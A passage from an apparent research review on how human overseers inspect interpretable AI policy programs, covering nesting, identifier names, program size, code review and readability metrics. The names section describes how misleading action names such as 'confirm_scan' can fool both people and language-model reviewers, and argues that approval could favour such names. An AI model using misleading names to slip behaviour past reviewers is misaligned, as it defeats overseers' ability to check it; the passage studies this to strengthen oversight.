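Counting down had a clearer effect on speed. It also seemed to raise the error rate, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran.

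Ajami and colleagues also compared a single long condition with the equivalent series of nested "if" statements. Players the researchers watched in person said the nested form was much easier. On average, people answered it slightly faster (19.5 seconds against 21.2) but got it wrong more often (20.8% against 14.2%). For the simplest pair, the error rates were 17.5% for the nested form and 8.2% for the single condition.

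The researchers treated the differences in errors as not significant. However, they tested only whether the long condition was harder, so they could not detect a difference in the other direction. For the simplest pair, the p-value was 0.999, so the opposite test would have given about 0.001. Luck can explain at least some of this gap, because the nested snippet could print any of seven digits and the single condition only two, so a player who guessed or slipped was more likely to be right with the single condition. Still, a policy program resembles the nested snippet in having several possible actions, so a reader can easily pick the wrong one.

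### What flattening does for a policy program

Policy programs should probably be flat lists if the aim is to save the overseer's time. It is much less clear whether a flat list helps people catch faults, partly because flattening can mean two different things.

Lubo Argumedo illustrates the nesting rule with the problem of finding the largest of three numbers. The nested solution compares the first two numbers and then, inside each branch, compares the larger with the third. The flat solution starts by taking the first number as the largest, replaces it if the second is larger, and then does the same with the third. The flat solution is simpler because a reader can take it one line at a time and remember only the largest number so far.

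Flattening the parcel robot's program does not simplify its logic in this way. Each rule still applies only if every earlier rule has failed. Written out in full, the fifth rule applies when the scanner is free and it is *not* the case that a person is near, the battery is low, the robot is at the shelf with a parcel, or a parcel is waiting. The negated part has the same form as the "none of these" condition that caused so many mistakes in Ajami and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who starts from a particular state can read down the list and dismiss the earlier rules one at a time, which works well. But an overseer who starts from a suspicious action and asks when it could happen has to go back up the list and negate each earlier condition.

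The designers could spare the overseer this by giving every rule its complete condition. The overseer could then read the rules separately and in any order. But the six rules would need 20 conditions in total instead of five (one for the first rule, two for the second and so on, with five each for the last two). Longer conditions also slow readers down. Ajami and colleagues found that people took about 17% longer to answer when a snippet checked three ranges instead of two, and there were signs that they made more mistakes.

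VIPER produces policies in the form of decision trees. In a balanced tree with eight actions, each action depends on three conditions, whereas the last action in a list of eight depends on seven. But in the range-checking experiment, readers took longer with "if" statements arranged as a tree than with a chain that did the same job (20.8 seconds against 16.7). They also made more errors with the tree (25.0% against 17.5%), though that difference could be chance. The snippets were too small for a tree to save readers many conditions, so the result may not hold for a policy with dozens of actions.

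Apart from the nesting experiment, whose methods were faulty, these experiments mainly show how quickly and accurately people can work out what code does with a given input. They provide less evidence about whether people would notice that a rule is in the wrong place. Suppose someone moves the parcel robot's charging rule down the list to just before `wait`. The conditions and actions are unchanged, and each rule still looks sensible on its own. But the robot now charges only when no parcel is waiting and the scanner is busy. On a quiet night, it would keep scanning its last parcel until the battery ran out.

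In the nested version, the same change would put `charge` five levels deep, under four conditions unrelated to the battery. An overseer might well notice that. If so, nesting would make this fault easier to find, even though it makes the program less pleasant to read and reading it takes longer.

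## How names inform and mislead readers

Without its names, the parcel robot's program would be little more than "if", "else", "and" and a figure of 15%. Almost everything a reader learns about the robot comes from identifiers, the names that the code's author chose for its conditions and actions. Policy programs are an extreme case, but names matter in ordinary software too. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) report in *How Developers Choose Names* that identifiers make up about two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects.

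### One action under three names

The robot's fifth rule makes it scan its last parcel again whenever it is idle. Suppose the author gives this action one of three other names and changes nothing about what the robot does:

```
else if scanner_free: scan_last_parcel_again
else if scanner_free: a5
else if scanner_free: confirm_scan
```

A reader who sees "again" in the first name knows that the robot has already scanned this parcel and may well ask why it should do so twice. With the original name, `scan_last_parcel`, the reader had to work out that the scan was a repeat.

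A reader can guess nothing from `a5`. They have to look up what the action does or admit that they can't judge the rule.

The third name, `confirm_scan`, suggests a purpose. A reader will probably assume that the robot is checking that the first scan registered, that it does this once per parcel, and that the check doesn't add to the depot's count. All three assumptions are wrong, but they sound like good practice, so the reader has little reason to look further. The name isn't clearly false, since a second scan does in a sense confirm the first.

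In top-down comprehension, as Wyrich and colleagues describe it, readers start with a hypothesis about what the code does and refine it until they can match it to particular lines. In bottom-up comprehension, they start from the lines and work towards the purpose. Names are among the main cues for top-down reading. It is faster because checking a guess takes less work than building an explanation from nothing, but readers may accept the guess without checking it.

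### Words, abbreviations and single letters

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, measured how much time good names save. They had 72 professional developers look for faults in 15-line C# functions. Each developer searched three functions for a semantic fault, such as a value stored in the wrong place. One function used whole words as names (`request`), one used abbreviations (`rqs`) and one used single letters. The developers then searched three more functions for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

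| Names | Faults of meaning found per minute | Median time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.78 | 84 s |
| Abbreviations | 0.65 | 99 s |
| Letters | 0.66 | 100 s |

Developers were about 19% faster with words than with the other two kinds of name, a small to medium effect (d = 0.32, measured within each person). The kind of name made no significant difference to how fast they found syntax errors, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for. This suggests that words helped because of their meaning, not because they are visually easier to read.

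Hofmeister and colleagues use a faulty login function to illustrate how descriptive names might help readers notice a bug. The function compares the password a person typed with the stored username. The mistake is obvious when the names are words (`password == user`), but when they are letters (`p == u1`), the reader has to remember what both stand for.

The experiment probably understates the value of words in one respect, because developers who saw letters could look up the meaning of every name in comments above each function. The abbreviations may also have been unusually bad, since a mechanical rule produced them. Feitelson points out that the rule turned "start" into `str`, which programmers normally read as "string".

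The more important limitation for an overseer is that the experiment measured how quickly successful participants found faults. Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to find a fault after three attempts, so the results can't show whether good names make people more likely to find one. The developers knew that every function contained a fault, whereas an overseer doesn't know whether there is one to find. The experiment also used no misleading whole-word names.

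Schankin, Berger and Holt found a similar gain in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*. Java developers located a semantic fault about 14% faster when the names were longer and more descriptive. The effect was clear only among the more experienced developers. This fits an earlier experiment, cited by Feitelson and colleagues, in which full names did not help novices find and fix faults. An overseer who doesn't program may therefore gain less from good names than these figures suggest.

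### Honest names that misled professionals

Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from widely used code libraries, with the method names removed. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others began with `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, then saw the original names restored in two batches, moving on when they felt ready or after ten minutes.

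The original names helped a great deal with three of the methods. One finds the first place in a text where any of several search terms occurs. Developers who had the names understood it in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who started with letters in place of names took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

The names did not clearly help with the other three methods, and they seem to have hurt in two. The method `replaceChars` swaps individual characters. Given "ab" and "xy", it turns every *a* into *x* and every *b* into *y*. Its inputs are named `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and three of the four developers who saw these names said within minutes that the method obviously replaces one piece of text with another. One of the three read on and corrected himself, but the other two kept their first answer. Everyone who started with letters instead of names got it right.

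Something similar happened with a method that shortens a text by cutting out its middle. One of its variables holds a number but had a name that suggested a piece of text. One developer who had the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while all those who started with letters in place of the names succeeded.

The numbers alone are too small to establish that these names were worse than letters. If two of the eight or nine developers would have got `replaceChars` wrong whatever names they saw, both would have been in the group with original names by chance about one time in five. But the second method showed the same pattern, and the developers' remarks show how the names misled them.

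The developers who started with letters also saw some or all of the original names later, so the study did not cleanly compare names with letters. With `replaceChars`, they never needed more than the first batch of names to reach the right answer. The names that misled people who saw them at the outset did not mislead people who had already studied the code. I take this as weak evidence about letters and somewhat better evidence about the order in which people should see the code and the names.

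The names misled these developers unintentionally. Avidan and Feitelson chose the methods for other reasons and discovered only during the experiment that half of them had poor names. Whoever named `searchChars` presumably thought the name was clear.

Hiding the names also had a drawback, because an accurate name can draw attention to a detail that careful readers overlook. One method reverses part of a list and stops one place before the end position it receives. The code contains a "- 1" that shows this, but every developer who started with letters missed it until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`.

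### Names borrowed from other programs

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that used deliberately misleading names. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates what short functions would return for a given input. Some students saw a function with its original variable names, some saw uninformative names such as `var_bc5a`, and some saw names taken from unrelated programs. For instance, a function that calculates a sequence of numbers was renamed `smoothArea`.

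| Right answers | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript functions | 43% | 21% | 26% |
| Python functions | 38% | 53% | 50% |
| All | 40% | 39% | 38% |

The bottom row shows little effect from names because it averages two results that point in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged wrong guesses, and that students read more carefully without them. Chance is a simpler explanation for the Python result, since each figure in the table's first two rows rests on only about 50 to 70 answers. Even with both languages combined, the difference between original and misleading names has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial harm or a modest benefit from misleading names.

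The timing is more informative. Students took 140 seconds on average with the original names and about a minute longer with the altered versions. Correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones for most versions of the code, but with misleading names they were slower in both languages. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this to mean that quick readers trusted the names while slower ones followed the code. This is plausible, but the experiment did not control how long anyone took.

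These results probably understate the danger to an overseer, for two reasons. First, the students had to trace the code whatever they thought of the names, because nobody can work out what a function returns for the input 14 from a name like `smoothArea`. An overseer, however, wants to know what a rule is for, and could infer an answer from a name like `confirm_scan`. Second, borrowed names tend not to fit their surroundings, which can make a reader suspicious, but `confirm_scan` fits a parcel depot well.

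### Language models as readers

An overseer short of time might ask a language model to explain the program. Experiments suggest that names can mislead models too.

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in a function with names from a different function, then asked models which of the two functions' descriptions matched the code. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and 76% with the borrowed ones. It still scored 99% with neutral placeholders such as `var0`, so the meaning of the borrowed names must have caused the drop. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 93% to 52%, which is about chance. Changes to the prompt and extra training did not remove the problem. Names mattered much less when the models had to identify a variable's type and the nearby code determined it.

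In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave Nguyen and colleagues' functions to seven small models. The best model got 64% right with either original or uninformative names, and 52% with misleading ones. The most experienced students got 56% right with misleading names and 40% with the originals but, judging by the published percentages, the higher figure comes from only 27 answers.

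Names can also lead a model to remember an answer instead of working it out. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), models sometimes gave the old output of a familiar problem after its correct output had changed. They did this far less often, and in many cases never, once the researchers had disguised the names. Other text can mislead models too. In an example from *CodeCrash* (2025), a model traced a variable correctly through a program, then went wrong because the program printed a misleading message that the variable was "dormant".

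The models in these experiments are older or much smaller than the best ones now available, so the effect sizes are out of date. But an overseer who asks a model for a second opinion may not get an independent one. If both assume that `confirm_scan` does what its name suggests, their agreement is no further evidence that it does.

### Why an overseer can't simply rely on good names

A good name saves overseers time because they don't have to work out from the code what the name already describes. They save the most time by trusting the name without checking it, because checking it means tracing the code.

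Good names are still useful for checking. They give a reader who traces the code a guess to test, and a mismatch like `password == user` is easier to see in words. It makes sense to treat each name as a claim by the author. For `confirm_scan`, an overseer could ask whether the action changes the number of recorded scans and whether it can run more than once for the same parcel. Answering either question would expose the problem, but the policy program only calls the action, so someone has to show the overseer what the action does.

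How much misleading names matter depends on where the policy came from. A search through a domain-specific language can only use the names its designers provided, whereas a language model writing a policy in Python can invent its own. Misleading names can then spread without any intent to deceive. If reviewers tend to question `scan_last_parcel_again` and approve `confirm_scan`, and developers keep or train on whatever reviewers approve, names like `confirm_scan` will become more common. This is an argument, not a finding, but it assumes only that reviewers sometimes take names on trust, as two of the professionals in Avidan and Feitelson's study did.

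### Fixing the vocabulary

One way to keep names from misleading readers is to not let the policy's author choose them. In the Karel language, for example, no program can rename `move`. The language's designers could write down what each name means, test that the action behaves that way, and check that readers understand the name as intended. They would need to do this only once for all policies written in the language.

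Readers' understanding of names needs checking. In their naming experiments, Feitelson and colleagues found that most developers usually understood a name someone else had chosen, but some did not. The difficult cases are likely to be edge cases, such as what `move` does when a wall is in the way. Designers should also avoid names that look alike. In *Identifier Name Similarities*, Wong, Abe and colleagues (2025) found a Java project that uses `agentName` for a single name and `agentNames` for a set of names. These are easy to misread, although the researchers did not test readers.

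Researchers have proposed standard vocabularies for ordinary software, but none of the experiments described here tested whether a fixed vocabulary helps people catch faults. Such a vocabulary would rule out `confirm_scan` but not the fifth rule, because `scan_last_parcel` accurately names an action that the robot should not take at that point. If the language lets authors define their own helper functions, they can also give those functions misleading names.

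### Hiding the names for one pass

Another reply is to have the overseer read the program first with neutral names and then with the originals. This is the best supported of the three replies because it is close to what Avidan and Feitelson did. Their developers avoided the mistakes that the original names caused, and still learned from the name `endIndexExclusive` when they saw it at the end. But the study had only nine developers, and they were explaining methods, not deciding whether to approve them.

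For the three methods with helpful names, readers who started with letters instead often needed at least twice as long. For neutral names, Feitelson recommends consecutive letters or words for a variable's technical role, such as `num1`, and advises against random strings and unrelated words because they distract readers.

A developer can work out what `a` is in a Java method from the way the code uses it, but an overseer can't do the same for `a5` in the parcel program, because the program contains nothing else about the action. Hiding names therefore makes sense for variables and helper functions that the program itself defines. For basic actions, the overseer would need a description in place of the name, such as "scans the most recent parcel and adds one to the scan count". Someone other than the policy's author should write that description.

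### Having someone else choose the names

The third reply is to give the code to another person with its names removed and ask them to supply new ones. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can do this. In one experiment, 71 people named the variables in a short program that picks the winners of a dairy company's quiz. In another, people named the variables in three real Python functions. The experiments tested whether the results of Feitelson and colleagues' study would hold up under a different method.

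In the original study, the median probability that two developers would choose the same name for the same thing was only 6.9%, and Alpern and colleagues also found that people seldom agreed. Some of the variation is in wording, and some is in which ideas the name includes. For example, one person might include "again" in the name of the fifth action and another might leave it out, without either being dishonest.

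Both studies also tried to get people to choose better names. Feitelson and colleagues taught participants to choose which ideas to include in a name, then choose a word for each, then combine the words. Judges preferred the resulting names by two to one. Alpern and colleagues confirmed that this method helps and found that just telling people longer names are better does not. Both studies used judges' ratings of the names' quality, and neither tested whether the new names helped anyone find a fault.

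The person choosing the names should see as little as possible of the author's wording. When Feitelson and colleagues described a credit card scheme in English using the word "benefit", nearly everyone put "benefit" in the names they chose. People who read the description in Hebrew also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus". Someone who had read in the author's notes that the robot "confirms" its scans would probably choose the name `confirm_scan` without being shown it.

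*Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which adding labels that named the algorithms in code improved readers' comprehension. An independent person could label the actions in a policy program in the same way, but they might misread the code and unintentionally give the overseer a false name.

Asking two people to name each action, instead of one, would give some protection against misleading names. They would rarely choose identical names, so a difference in wording alone would mean little. But if one wrote `check_label` and the other `rescan_last_parcel`, they would disagree about what the action is for, and the overseer would know which rule to trace first. Nobody appears to have tried this.

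## How the size of a program limits checking

The experiments on nesting and names used code short enough to read line by line, but policy programs can be much longer. Longer programs are presumably harder to check, but a program that is small by one measure can be enormous by another, and this affects which kinds of checking are practical.

### Length, steps and paths

A program's size can mean the length of its text, which someone has to read to see the whole program. It can also mean the number of steps, which is how many tests a person works through to find the action for one state. A third measure is the number of paths from the first line to an action, each of which could be wrong on its own.

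The table compares the parcel robot's program with a balanced decision tree of depth 10. Each input to the tree goes through ten yes-or-no tests in a row, and the result of each test determines the next one.

| | Parcel robot | Tree of depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of text | 12 | 3,070 |
| Tests for one decision | 1 to 5 | 10 |
| Paths | 6 | 1,024 |

Each question doubles the number of branches, so after ten questions the tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, the end points that specify an action. It contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests. In code, each test takes an "if" line and an "else" line, and each leaf takes one line, for a total of 3,070 lines.

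Finding one action in the tree takes only twice as many tests as following the longest path in the parcel robot's program, but the tree has about 170 times as many paths and 256 times as many lines. A flat list with as many paths as the tree would need up to 1,023 tests for one decision.

Short programs can have many paths too. Ten consecutive "if" statements that may each adjust a robot's speed take up 20 lines and allow up to 1,024 paths. The Karel program for climbing stairs has six lines, but its loops can run any number of times, so the code doesn't limit how many steps the program can execute.

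### Checking one decision and checking them all

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand which action a policy takes in a given state. It depends mainly on the number of steps, so even a deep decision tree can be easy to simulate. If the tree is ten levels deep, an overseer can pick a state, answer at most ten questions and see whether the resulting action is acceptable.

An overseer learns little about the other paths from this kind of spot check. If one of the tree's 1,024 leaves is bad, an overseer who checks 20 leaves at random has about a 2% chance of checking the bad one. Checking every leaf at 30 seconds each would take eight and a half hours, and an overseer who misjudged one leaf in a hundred would make about ten mistakes. If the same overseer checked the parcel robot's six paths, they would have a 94% chance of making no mistakes.

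An overseer who already suspects a particular action can do better by listing only the leaves that lead to it.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish between understanding a model's result for one input and understanding all its decision paths. They tested only the first. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes or no) and a small neural network by hand, then said what the answer would be if the input changed slightly. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried properly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time on either question.

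| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees were clearly the easiest, but nearly a quarter of people still got a single decision wrong. The participants were paid online volunteers working with inputs that had the meaningless names `a` and `b`, so a trained overseer should do better.

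The researchers also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. In their example, an answer five levels down a tree takes 17 operations and one ten levels down takes 32, while the number of leaves in a balanced tree would rise from 32 to 1,024. People took longer as the count of operations increased. Their accuracy clearly fell only for trees, perhaps because the other models covered a narrower range of counts. Slack and colleagues also cite experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down without significantly affecting accuracy.

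Researchers have also used spot checks on policies. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gave 30 people a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them which action it would choose in each of four states. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, describe the same kind of task with 50 people.

The trees printed in the later paper stop after three tests to keep them legible, but the reported game scores come from the full trees. One printed leaf covers 76,141 recorded states and assigns them action 7. The neural network that the tree copies chose a different action in 242 of those states. A reader of the shortened tree can see that the leaf matches the network in 99.7% of states, but not what happens in the rest. Shortening a tree makes it much easier to read but removes the rare behaviour that an overseer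 might most need to see.

### Using a computer's effort to estimate a reader's

User studies are expensive, so researchers would like to estimate simulatability by computer. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurements. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for a person's effort in working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

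Neither number is much use for comparing policies if one policy calls a fast software library and another is a page of plain code. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into Python that performs each operation in sequence. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, a linear policy might appear only as `policy.predict(s)`. Unfolded, it becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one for each possible action, followed by comparisons that pick the largest. Before unfolding, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of how many parameters they had.

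The researchers distilled trained networks into about 40,000 policies, which took the form of linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. Most were for simple control tasks, and the rest were for simulated robots and Atari games. Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy gave the best trade-off between reward and these measures on every task. A small network did best on a lunar landing task, and a tree on Pong.

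Kohler and colleagues say these results validate their method because the results agree with earlier user studies. But they recruited no readers of their own, and most of the user studies they cite are about classifiers, for example in medicine, not policies that act step by step.

The comparison is also too easy to pass, because when two measures rank policies in opposite orders, one of them is likely to match whatever people already believe. The researchers count the trees' advantage on time as agreement with studies in which people found trees easier to understand. They count the networks' advantage on bytes as agreement with an argument by Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. In a further check, formal verification of networks took longer as either measure rose, but a machine does that verification, so the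 result does not show how hard the networks are for people to read.

The measures may also fail to track human effort in more specific ways. A computer takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, but a person working by hand takes longer to multiply. Byte counts also rise with some things that help readers, such as indentation and descriptive names. With Python's usual four spaces per level, the depth-10 tree contains more than 100,000 spaces of indentation. If authors choose their own names, changing `scan_last_parcel` to `a5` saves 14 bytes, and changing it to the misleading `confirm_scan` saves four.

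Time per decision is a more credible measure than size in bytes, because Slack and colleagues found that a similar measure, the number of operations, correlated with how long people took. Kohler and colleagues offer no comparable evidence for bytes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which builds on their work and uses the number of leaves as its measure, acknowledges that controlled user studies are still necessary.

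### Length as a hidden cause

Longer code tends to have more branches, more names and deeper nesting. A measure of any of these may therefore appear to predict faults only because it tracks length, which is a confounder. Lubo Argumedo's nesting experiment had this problem, since the flatter methods were also shorter.

Partial correlation is a standard way to remove the effect of length. If *r* stands for an ordinary correlation, M for the measure, F for faults and L for length, the correlation between M and F with length held constant is

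(r(M,F) − r(M,L) × r(F,L)) / √((1 − r(M,L)²) × (1 − r(F,L)²))

Suppose a measure of branching has a correlation of 0.5 with faults, and program length has a correlation of 0.8 with branching and 0.6 with faults. The partial correlation between branching and faults, controlling for length, is then only 0.04, so branching adds almost nothing to a prediction of faults based on length.

*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes work by El Emam and colleagues on a well-known set of measures for object-oriented code, which programmers organise into units called classes. Most of the measures were no longer associated with faults once the researchers controlled for class size. According to *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022), several studies have concluded that other code measures add no new information about future maintenance once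 their correlation with size is removed. Others disagree, but still accept that size is the most important measure.

*Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics* (2020) found that length correlated with most of the measures tested, but that the strong links between measures appeared mainly in the largest quarter of classes. The effects of length and structure may therefore be easier to separate in small programs.

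However, holding length constant isn't always sensible. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) points out that making parts of a program depend more on each other usually requires more code, so it makes little sense to ask what greater dependence would do at the same length. Similarly, giving the parcel robot another rule always adds text. An overseer has to deal with both length and dependence, and needs to separate them only when deciding what to change.

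### Repeated code

Two programs of the same length can take very different amounts of effort to read. In *How programmers read regular code*, Jbara and Feitelson studied "regular" code, which repeats a pattern several times with small changes. They wrote a regular version and a shorter, non-regular version of two image-processing functions. Eighteen students and two faculty members each read one version while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then explained what it did.

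| Function and version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, regular | 53 | 18 | 66.5 |
| Median, non-regular | 34 | 13 | 65.0 |
| Diamond, regular | 46 | 17 | 92.0 |
| Diamond, non-regular | 26 | 14 | 49.1 |

The longer versions were no harder to understand, even though they also had more branches. For the diamond function, readers of the longer version scored significantly higher. Average times were similar, about 26 minutes for regular code and 29 for non-regular. With only four to six people per version, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the results clearly don't fit the idea that 20 extra lines must make code harder to understand.

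Readers saved effort by paying less attention to later repeats. In the median function, the first of eight repeats received 20% of the time readers spent looking at the repeated code, and the last received 4%. Jbara and Feitelson found that an exponential curve described the decline best, and estimated that each repeat received about 78% as much viewing time as the one before it in the median function and about 67% in the diamond function. They suggest that complexity measures should give later repeats less weight. Measuring a policy's length after unfolding its loops would instead give every copy full weight.

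Skimming works well if the repeats all follow the same pattern. Suppose the parcel depot has eight aisles, and the policy has a rule for each that stops the robot from entering if someone is there. If the rule for aisle seven mistakenly checks aisle six, the robot can drive into an occupied aisle. The rule looks almost identical to the others and comes where readers are paying least attention. Jbara and Feitelson did not plant faults in the repeats, so their experiment didn't measure how often readers would miss one like this. They cite work by Beller and colleagues, who found that the last line or statement in a series of repeats is more likely to contain an error.

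A computer can compare the eight rules and highlight every difference, which would show the overseer where to look. Writing the rule once and applying it to all the aisles would remove the problem.

### Reviewing more code at once

Code review, in which programmers read a colleague's changes before accepting them, is probably the closest common equivalent of an overseer's job. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli ran an experiment with 50 participants in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. The participants performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites this result and a study by dos Santos and Nunes, in which larger changes did worse on every outcome the researchers used as signs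 of effective review.

Baum and colleagues also found that working memory was associated with finding faults that involve separate parts of the code, but only weakly with finding other faults. This suggests one reason why larger programs are harder to check. An overseer can spot a bad threshold by comparing one line with a statement of what the threshold should be, but to notice that the parcel robot's charging rule comes too late in the list, they have to keep the earlier rules in mind.

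Readers can also run out of attention. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers planted one fault in the first file and another in the last without telling the participants, and swapped the two files for about half of the group.

| Fault | Found when first | Found when last |
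|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

One of the study's two faults was a wrong threshold, which resembles a fault that a policy program might contain. A comment said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. Moving this fault from the first file to the last cut the odds of finding it by 64%. For the other fault, a missing instruction that let the program run on into the wrong case, the difference could be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. For each fault, almost three quarters of participants or more said that its position had not affected whether they found it.

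This experiment shows that an error's position can affect whether reviewers catch it in fewer than 320 lines of code. Even when the wrong threshold came first, 39% of reviewers missed it. Because the experiment varied the order of the code and not the amount, it doesn't show how quickly performance falls as programs grow.

Records from real projects cover much larger changes, but they are harder to interpret. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 sets of changes to open-source software. Each additional file in a set reduced the odds that a given file would receive any review comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. But files in changes of around ten files were less likely to need a later bug fix than files in very small or very large changes. The effect was small, and the researchers identified bug fixes partly by searching for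 words such as "fix" in developers' notes, so this is weak evidence that medium-sized changes are safest.

Review comments are also an imperfect measure of whether reviewers find misbehaviour. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that most defects found in review concern how easy the code is to understand and change, not its visible behaviour. A policy's overseer is looking mainly for defects in behaviour.

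None of these studies establishes a maximum length for a policy program. Google's engineering guidance, which is advice and not an experimental result, calls 100 lines a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines usually too large. The depth-10 tree is three times as long as the 1,000-line figure. Overseers could review it in parts, because each branch depends only on the tests above it. With a long flat list, they would have to keep track of the conditions of every earlier rule. In either case, two overseers could read the parts in opposite orders so that the same part doesn't come last for both.

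## Whether readability and complexity metrics measure understanding

A limit on the number of lines uses a simple readability metric, a number computed from code and meant to predict how well people will read or understand it. Software tools compute hundreds of others. With a good metric, a computer could reject unreadable policy programs before an overseer spent time on them. But the metric would need construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is named after. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) cites reports that researchers have validated as few as twelve of the metrics in use.

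### Counting branches in the parcel robot's program

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent routes through a program. If the program is drawn as a flow chart with N boxes and E arrows, the metric is

E − N + 2

For a program like the parcel robot's, this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The flat and nested versions both make five decisions, so both score 6. (Tools that count "and" as another decision give both a 7.)

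Programmers who find nested code harder to follow will think this result misses that difficulty. The software company SonarSource designed another metric, cognitive complexity, to account for it. Campbell (2021) argues in *Cognitive Complexity* that McCabe's metric is excellent for judging how hard code is to test but unsatisfactory for judging how hard it is to maintain. Cognitive complexity adds one point for each "if", "else if", "else" and loop, and one for each unbroken run of "and" or "or". It adds another point to an "if" or a loop for every level of nesting around it.

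| Part of the program | Flat version | Nested version |
|---|---|---|
| Five conditions | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 |
| "Else" lines | 1 | 5 |
| One "and" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 21 |

The suggested limit for a Java method is 15, so a tool with that setting would pass the flat version and flag the nested one. Both versions contain the rule that makes the robot scan its last parcel repeatedly. Deleting this rule from the flat version would lower its score from 7 to 6, and so would deleting the rule about stopping for people. Moving the charging rule to the wrong place in the list, or renaming `scan_last_parcel` to `confirm_scan`, would leave the score at 7.

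The metric also gives a balanced decision tree of depth 10 a score ten times that of a flat list with the same number of actions (10,240 versus 1,024), even though finding one action can take far fewer tests in the tree.

Other metrics mix several counts. A common version of the maintainability index, on which higher scores are supposed to be better, is

171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

where G is cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of lines. V is the Halstead volume, the number of symbols in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of *different* symbols. Many tools rescale the result or add a bonus for comments. Length dominates the formula. Doubling L costs about 11 points even if nothing else changes, which is as much as adding 49 decisions.

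### Learning readability from ratings

The formulas above rest on their designers' ideas about what makes code hard. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer started from readers' opinions instead. They showed 120 computer science students the same 100 snippets of Java and collected 12,000 ratings from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). The snippets each contained three simple statements and averaged 7.7 lines.

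The average ratings fell into two clusters, so Buse and Weimer trained a classifier to predict whether a snippet belonged to the more readable or the less readable one. Its inputs were features a computer can count, such as line length, indentation, blank lines, comments, and the number and length of names. The classifier was right about 80% of the time. Its output had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the average rating, compared with 0.55 for a typical student. The classifier therefore predicted the average rating better than one student did, but predicting ratings is a different skill from reading code.

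Buse and Weimer deliberately left "readability" undefined and removed most of each snippet's context to isolate the effect of small details. They did not test whether the students understood the snippets. The model therefore measures how code looks to people who see a few lines of it. It uses only features of names such as length, so the main difference it could detect between `scan_last_parcel` and the misleading `confirm_scan` is that the second is four characters shorter.

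They did find that low scores were associated with more bug repairs across more than two million lines of code. This is better evidence of practical value than agreement with ratings. But it concerns where programmers make mistakes, not whether a reader looking for one will find it.

Later models use richer features. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, use a language model to measure how surprising each piece of code is. If the model gives a piece of text *t* the probability *p* after reading everything before it, the surprisal is

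−log₂ p(t | preceding code)

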